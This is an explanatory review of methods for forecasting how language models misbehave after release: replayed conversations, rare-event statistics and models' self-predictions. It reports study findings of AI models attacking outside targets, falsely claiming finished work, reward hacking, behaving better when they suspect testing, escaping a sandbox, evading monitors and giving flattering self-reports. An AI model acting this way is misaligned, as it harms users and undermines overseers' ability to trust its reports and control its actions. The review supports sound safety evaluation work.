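OpenAI says that monitoring of real internal use showed increases "of similar magnitude" to those in the simulation, but gives no figures. The simulation was also not strictly a forecast made in advance, because some of the work it replayed came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even an accurate forecast of how an agent behaves with OpenAI's employees may not hold for OpenAI's customers, as the company acknowledges. People give agents different instructions, and small differences can have large effects. OpenAI reports results from UK AISI, which gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A forecast based on users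 who state such limits could therefore greatly underestimate the rate of such attacks for users who don't.

Other models also simulated the tools in UK AISI's experiment, and Astra sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulations. Nobody yet knows how much this influenced its actions. If it attacked only targets it had recognised as fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

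### Forecasting from public conversations

Outsiders don't even have the private conversations. The best-tested substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with the rates in real use. The WildChat forecasts had a mean multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. If a forecast is 50 bad replies per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means the real rate is about 20 or 120. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

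Sheahan and Carroll added two older models and found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair given that the conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. But a factor of 11 in either direction is too wide to settle most arguments about whether a model is safe to release. The method seems more useful for separating common faults from rare ones.

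The forecasts are least accurate for the behaviour that agents are most likely to show. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories connected with agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The raw errors in these were about 37 times larger than in the others. They also report an average error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures can't both be ordinary averages, since an error is never below 1. Perhaps one or two very large errors account for most of the larger figure. In any case, short chats from 2023 contain few situations in which a model could misuse a tool.

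Most outsiders also can't read a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference of that size could be due to chance ($p = 0.115$). In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Hiding uncertainty was the category affected most, with the error roughly tripling. Without the reasoning, a model that doubts its answer but states it firmly looks like one that is sure.

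The average probably understates the problem for some categories, such as fabricated facts. A grader that can't read the model's reasoning can find false statements but can't distinguish deliberate fabrications from mistakes.

Developers sometimes briefly give selected testers more access. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

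Companies can't share their users' chats with one another, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat dataset with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

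This agreement is hard to interpret. WildChat is mostly ordinary requests and Petri is meant to provoke serious misconduct, so both may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. The judge was also an OpenAI model comparing OpenAI's models with competitors'. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share any bias the first judge had.

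The larger problem is that outsiders can't check their forecasts until the developer publishes what its model did in real use. Sheahan and Carroll knew how accurate WildChat was only because they had OpenAI's private rates. They also ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safeguards, which an outsider may not be able to reproduce. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other developers' models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT, and they encourage those developers to test it.

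### What OpenAI has published since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but has released much less about how they turned out:

| Model, 2026 | Forecast from replays | Later comparison with real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | ChatGPT rates; internal coding also replayed | OpenAI said a fair check of the ChatGPT forecasts was infeasible |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | ChatGPT rates; more severe misbehaviour in internal coding | Similar increase in internal coding, without figures |
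| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT (August) | None in the system card | No forecast to check |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 53% fewer severe flags in internal coding | None apparent |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | 36% fewer severe flags in internal coding | None apparent |

The GPT-5.5 forecasts should have been the next test of the method in ChatGPT, but by July OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered the real rates no longer comparable with the forecasts. For example, in April OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models in that category, so most of the fall must have come from the change in measurement.

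Improving the simulation was sensible, but OpenAI could have kept the old version long enough to score the old forecasts. It said it would "prioritize" being able to make the comparison in future system cards. The safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card don't compare GPT-5.6 Sol's ChatGPT forecasts with real use or include similar ChatGPT forecasts for Astra.

OpenAI published a useful partial check in July. Replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through the same model gave a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment, but this leaves out any error caused by users changing their habits.

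In July, OpenAI mostly forecast little change. It expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40 per cent fewer harmful replies on mental health. It also expected about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work and 10 per cent less hidden uncertainty. Only these four changes passed its statistical test, which one unchanged category in ten could pass by luck. If there were about 20 categories, as in the earlier trial, about two would pass by luck, so some of the four predicted changes may not be real.

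In August OpenAI replaced the everyday model in ChatGPT. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes a disagreement between a test and real use, though it contains no simulated forecast. In invented conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent with the previous model to 90.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's online experiments showed no increase in bad replies on the subject. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The card gives no figures from the online experiments, so readers can't tell whether the test was wrong or the experiments were too small to detect a rise.

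OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, counts this small are consistent with a true reduction of about 30 to 70 per cent. Minor flags also fell, from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks, although Astra searched for credentials more often. In a similar simulation, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol received 42 severe flags, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the true reduction there could be as small as 6 per cent.

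Astra might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags. Astra may still have had suspicions that it didn't write down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter announcement published on the same day, reports that severe flags halved but doesn't include the figures on evaluation awareness.

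The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra's reasoning reveals less. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's severe actions less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions like deleting a database, which OpenAI thinks a monitor could usually recognise from the action alone. It is more plausible for subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor research, which looks like an honest mistake.

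## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

A failure a thousand times rarer than the severe misbehaviour OpenAI's monitor flagged in GPT-6 Astra would probably not have appeared in the replayed coding tasks. Such a failure could still matter, because people send language models billions of queries a day.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no case of a certain failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ conversations in a row are all free of the failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean test only 5 per cent of the time:

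$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate may still be about 3 in a million after a million conversations without a failure. That would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The rate may also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

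The rule assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in a million.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. A billion real conversations would include about 100.

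### The detection limit in the GPT-5.4 study

A single strange reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook, so the team used a stricter standard when it looked for new kinds of fault in GPT-5.4. It assumed only that its audit would notice any new fault that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault and accepted a 5 per cent risk of missing any of them, or 0.5 per cent for each. The detection limit $\theta$ is then the smallest rate for which

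$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 cases in } 700{,}000] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

This gives 2.86 per 100,000, or about 0.003 per cent. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only about one time in 200.

The finding that GPT-5.4 showed no new kind of fault therefore does not rule out faults rarer than that limit, including one that would occur 28,000 times in a billion replies. It also assumes that the audit catches every kind of fault that occurs at least ten times. If the audit recognised only half the cases and needed to recognise ten, the limit would double.

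The 700,000 conversations existed only after release. With 200,000 replayed conversations, roughly what the team had from GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives a limit of 10 per 100,000. The limit falls only in proportion to the sample size, so a developer would need to replay about 20 billion replies to rule out a fault that occurs once in a billion.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer can get more out of a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this, mostly at Anthropic. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and grant it once. They call the probability that a given query $x$ produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability:

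$$p(x) = \Pr[\text{a reply to } x \text{ shows the behaviour}]$$

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to rise as people send more queries. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use for the similar problem of estimating the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

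In an invented example, the worst query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the worst in a typical thousand has one of 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst query's probability |
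|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested a thousand queries would probably have seen no failures, but could forecast that at least one of 100,000 users will find a wording that makes the system fail about once in 60 attempts.

To make such forecasts, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, they assume that among the highest scores

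$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Only one query in $n$ scores above the level at which $S = 1/n$, so the forecast score of the worst query in $n$, and its probability, are

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Some theory supports the straight line. The highest values in large samples from many distributions tend towards one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that produces this line. But the argument for choosing the Gumbel is an analogy with how models improve during training, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

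Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 per cent.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when each gets a single reply, or $1-\prod_i(1-p(x_i))$.

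The total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing instructions for a poison, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities on a sample of 100 to 1,000 of these queries, forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and then measured it. To save computing power, they mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which is much lower than the probability of a harmful answer in any wording.

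They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the errors were:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of about 50 | factor of about 240 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | factor of about 6 | factor of about 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

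The typical error of 50 times is an average over very uneven results. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. If the 72 per cent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was still below two percentage points.

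The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, though these probabilities were much higher to begin with, which leaves less room for a large ratio. When no test query worked more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75 per cent of the time, but this hit rate doesn't measure false alarms.

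They also tested misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the team measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose the worse answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the worst prompt's probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no tested prompt had pushed the probability above one half, and there the advantage was small, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also not match what it does in a real task.

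In all of these checks, Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on held-out queries that a model had written from the same instructions as the test queries, not on production traffic. This shows that the method can predict the effect of more queries of the same kind, but real users may send different kinds. They say they did not study such shifts.

The researchers extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and in another of their experiments the forecasts overestimated the risk by more the further the researchers extrapolated. They also fitted the line to only ten data points, so a different test sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

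### Sampling likely failures more heavily

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample mainly where failures are likely and then correct the estimated failure rate for this oversampling. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for future versions of deployment simulation.

Suppose users ask a model to delete files in one conversation in 10,000, and the model deletes the wrong ones in 2 per cent of those conversations. The overall failure rate is then 2 per million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one deletion request and almost certainly no failure.

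The tester instead fills half the sample with deletion requests. Among those 5,000 conversations the model fails about 100 times. The raw failure rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent, which is far too high. But deletion requests make up half the sample and only 1 in 10,000 real conversations, so the tester has drawn them 5,000 times too often. Each failure should count as 1/5,000 of a case:

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000}}{10{,}000} = \frac{0.02}{10{,}000} = 2 \text{ per million}$$

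The corrected estimate is right, and seeing 100 failures makes it fairly precise. Random sampling would have needed about 50 million conversations to find as many. In general, if $p(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in real use, $q(x)$ is how often the tester samples it, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

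The estimate is reliable only if the tester has guessed correctly where failures occur. In the example, the figure of 2 per million is precise only for failures on deletion requests. The other 5,000 conversations are ordinary ones, which the tester has sampled at half their normal frequency, so each failure among them would count as two. A single one would raise the estimate to about 200 per million. Even if none appears, the failure rate in ordinary conversations could still be as high as 600 per million by the rule of three.

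In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied this correction to a model's inputs. They estimated how often three very small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random input of a certain kind, such as Spanish words or scraps of computer code. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

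They used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. They compared this with a method that needs no examples of the failure. The second method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat random sampling.

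The comparison makes every method look somewhat better than it should, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer would not have those probabilities. They also report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. The method based on recombined activity tends to overestimate, and it can score better if underestimates are penalized heavily. Overestimating seems better than underestimating when a failure could kill people.

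Methods that skip the search are also worth pursuing because a search can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular password, a tester could search for years without finding that password. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, even though the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

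Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, hold the query fixed and apply the correction to the replies. They first show that testing one reply per query can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had complied at least once with 74 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 per cent rate for its most likely reply but reached only 63.9 per cent after repeated attempts, a difference that the usual one-reply test did not reveal.

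Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal activity to make it less inclined to refuse, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. A reply that the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to write counted as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from repeatedly sampling the original model but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

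Seemingly harmless changes of wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to answer a question. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 28 per cent chance of answering the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. The lower estimate is far too small to check with 10,000 replies, but the contrast shows that a developer learns little from testing one phrasing.

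Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and describe the forecast as accurate. They again checked it against held-out test queries. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, most of the held-out requests were rewordings of questions that also appeared in some form in the 30 per cent, which makes the forecast easier. The technique requires the model's weights, so most outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

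| | What varies | Models | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries and system prompts | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Held-out queries written by a model |
| Wu and Hilton | Random inputs | Very small models | 4.3 billion runs |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to a fixed query | Small open models | 10,000 replies per query; held-out rewordings |

Outsiders can estimate the rates of some rare behaviors in closed models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only prompts and responses to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long replies. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the probability of a very long reply is 1 in 100. With a few more steps, the method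 can estimate the probability of much rarer events. But they generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure rather than taking them from users, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### New tools, new uses and new abilities

All these estimates describe an existing set of inputs. If a kind of conversation never occurs in that set, its $p(x)$ is zero, and no weighting can make the estimate cover it. For example, even a million clean short runs of the long-running OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox would have put no upper limit on how often it might misbehave in long runs.

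Replaying old conversations can also miss risks that arise when a model gains new abilities. For example, attackers won't look for ways to abuse a chatbot's access to bank accounts before it has that access. Williams and colleagues accept that old conversations may not reveal these risks even with weighted sampling, and say that developers need other kinds of tests for them.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that a developer can update the forecast as real queries arrive and act before the worst ones become dangerous. This would gradually make the method usable for a new tool, though the data would still come from its first users.

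## Does asking a model how it would behave predict what it does?

Asking a model how it would behave predicts very little about what it does. In the most thorough study so far, models' descriptions of their own behaviour had almost no correlation with what they did, and asking them about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour at least as well. Other researchers have found that a model's stated preferences can predict its behaviour, mainly when the behaviour closely resembles the question. Asking does take only one short prompt, and it works for any situation that somebody can describe. Replaying past conversations can't test a tool that users have never had, and a realistic test of a long task takes a lot of work to build.

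### Nine tests and fifteen ways of predicting the results

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine existing or adapted tests. Eight measure tendencies such as demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules, and the ninth measures accuracy on exam questions for comparison. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model both with and without reasoning before answering, which makes twelve entries in total.

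In their sycophancy test, for example, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of many academic subjects. Whenever it gets one right, a simulated user insists that a different option is correct. The model's measured rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandons. Separately, the researchers describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They compare the predicted and measured rates across 23 subjects.

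The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, so it doesn't measure whether the overall level is right. If a model caves 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time in three subjects, predictions of 1, 3 and 5 per cent score a perfect 1, although each is too low by a factor of ten.

Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0 per cent of the time on every subject. A constant prediction can't distinguish the risky subjects from the safe ones, so it scores zero. When the researchers showed the model the exact questions and asked about each one, the correlation rose to 0.20. The average rate at which the other models gave in was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37, and it didn't require asking Llama anything.

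Even a high score would not prove self-knowledge. A model that correctly predicts it will give in more often on moral disputes than on algebra may have learned from its training text that AI assistants tend to do this. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked whether other models' answers predicted the behaviour just as well.

These are the main results, averaged over the models and tests. The last column gives the average gap between predicted and measured rates, in percentage points, for the methods that produce a rate on that scale.

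| How the prediction was made | Correlation with behaviour | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads a description and says how often it would act | 0.04 | −19 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | −7 |
| Model says in which of two situations it is likelier to act | 0.22 | – |
| Model sees its own record in other situations | 0.19 | – |
| Another model sees that record | 0.28 | – |
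| Model sees the exact test items | 0.24 | −9 |
| Same items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | −2 |
| Other models' answers about themselves on those items | 0.35 | −8 |
| Researchers run the model on invented proxy scenarios | 0.14 | −11 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | −1 |

More information helped, but the model had no advantage in using it. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Models' answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

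Claude Sonnet 4, the outside model that read the records, may just be a better reader than some of the models it was compared with. To check this, the researchers had six models read one another's records. The models predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted other models' behaviour from those models' records.

The general question's lead over the personal one, 0.16 to 0.04, is less certain. In a follow-up on six models, the researchers also removed the word "you" from the description of the situation, and both versions then did about equally badly, at 0.06 and 0.07. It is safer to conclude that asking about the model itself adds nothing.

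Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before scoring the final data, and report that nine were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong. Individual correlations are uncertain because some tests had only seven situations in the final data, but the averages are based on more than 80 combinations of model and test.

### What other models' behaviour can predict

The correlation of 0.53 means the same situations tend to be risky for most models. If other models often give in on philosophy questions and rarely on chemistry questions, a new model will probably do the same.

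A forecast based on other models' behaviour doesn't show how one model differs from the rest. Suppose the other models cave 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time in three subjects and a new model caves 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time. The forecast correlates perfectly with the new model's behaviour but is 30 points too low in every subject. In the study, such forecasts were off by 18 points on average, compared with 25 for the models' own reports. An 18-point error is still hardly precise enough to decide whether a model is safe to release.

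The figure also depends on someone having run other models through the same situations, so it doesn't help with the unfamiliar situations that make asking a model attractive. Like the "no change" forecast in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 trial, it relies on models behaving alike.

Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation mainly to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself. Measurement noise means that even a perfect predictor would score below 1. If $r$ is the correlation with other models' behaviour and $c$ is the highest score the noise allows, the share of real variation that other models do not explain is

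$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

For example, if $r$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is 56 per cent. In the study it was about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, 10 per cent for reward hacking and 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules. A model that knew nothing about itself could predict its exam accuracy almost as well as one that did, because all the models find the same subjects hard. Self-knowledge could make more difference on the airline test, but the self-reports there had a correlation of 0.01.

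That is still not a fair test of self-knowledge. The airline test is a long exchange with a customer who keeps pushing for something the rules forbid. Even the models that were given the exact test item got only its opening, so they may have failed because they couldn't predict what the customer would do next.

Weak evidence suggests that models' answers help predict their behaviour beyond what other models' behaviour can explain. After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour explained, answers from models that had seen the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge or a reading of the questions that any careful model might have produced.

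The weak result for proxy scenarios matters for automated audits, which also rely on invented situations. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 25 scenarios for each condition, ran the model twice on each and graded what it did. This method used the most resources, but on average it predicted the original tests no better than the general question, which took one prompt.

It did much better on Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, with a correlation of 0.56. Showing GPT-5.5 the original scenarios reduced the correlation to 0.27. It then copied surface details, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely the pressures that led to misconduct. Models behaved well in nearly all its copies of a scenario where they could let someone die, but some misbehaved up to 85 per cent of the time in the original.

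### The bias towards flattering answers

Asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general shifts its predictions up or down more reliably than it changes their accuracy. On the six tests where a high rate means misconduct, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they had seen the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high score is good, models predicted slightly higher scores for themselves.

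The wording of the question seems to change what kind of answer a model gives. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer zero when asked how often it would do something bad, but it tends to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the follow-up on wording, 72 per cent of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of their answers about AI agents in general.

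Spelling out the misconduct made the predictions worse. In the reward-hacking test, a model can earn more points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would do so 75 per cent of the time on average when it read only a general description. When the researchers explained exactly what would count as reward hacking, its prediction fell to zero. Defining the misbehaviour before asking about it may therefore produce a less honest-looking answer than asking vaguely.

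But a lower answer isn't always less accurate. On reward hacking, models that were given a description and asked about themselves came within 2 points of their real average, while their estimate for AI agents in general was 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison of levels after seeing the final data, so it deserves less weight than the claims they fixed in advance. Still, the 15-point shift was fairly consistent in direction, and a model's saying "I would never do that" should not reassure a developer.

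To test whether the models could describe their behaviour accurately but were deliberately giving false answers, the researchers used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They gave each model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate for that behaviour, without the model having to admit to it directly. Across four tests with six models, the average correlation between these estimates and actual behaviour was 0.00.

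Other attempts to get more candid answers worked only for individual models. A prompt that used slang and assured the model that models do this all the time produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model on one test, but flat denials or noise from others. This makes simple embarrassment an unlikely explanation for the overall result. It doesn't rule out deliberate concealment, because a model hiding its behaviour could also give a false count.

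### Larger models

The study found no clear evidence that self-reports predict behaviour better in larger models than in smaller ones. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher in the larger models. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible.

Across the twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give somewhat better self-reports, but the trend could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.12$). The larger models clearly did better in some cases, such as when they reasoned about the exact items, but in those cases they improved just as much at predicting AI agents in general.

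The comparison leaves out the agentic tests because several of the larger models hardly ever misbehaved in them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, did nothing wrong in any of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions, each of which the researchers ran 20 times, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. We can't tell from the study whether these models are that well behaved or whether they recognised a well-known public test.

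### Training a model to predict itself

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing its own habits correctly, so a model might do better with practice. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried this with models that are now old. They asked a model about a reply it had not yet given. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its reply would be "u". They checked each prediction by giving the model the prompt in a separate conversation.

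Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers then trained both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies better than Llama did when both were trained on GPT-4o's behaviour.

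Binder and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own behaviour, which they call introspection. They suggest that the model internally computes its reply, then identifies the property it was asked about.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. Two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each harder for the other to predict, even if neither introspects. Having each model predict the other rules out the possibility that one is simply better at prediction. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model may learn to predict another more easily the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself.

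A second experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't train it to predict its new behaviour, but its predictions partly followed the change. Where its replies changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent.

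However, the successes were mostly on short replies. The models couldn't beat simple guessing when asked about the mood of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They could learn to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but no better than another model could. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. This is their most relevant result for conduct that matters after release, and it agrees with what Blandfort and Pawar found two years later.

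Blandfort and Pawar also repeated this kind of training on four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Results for the other three models were much the same. Predicting a single reply and describing one's usual behaviour seem to be separate abilities.

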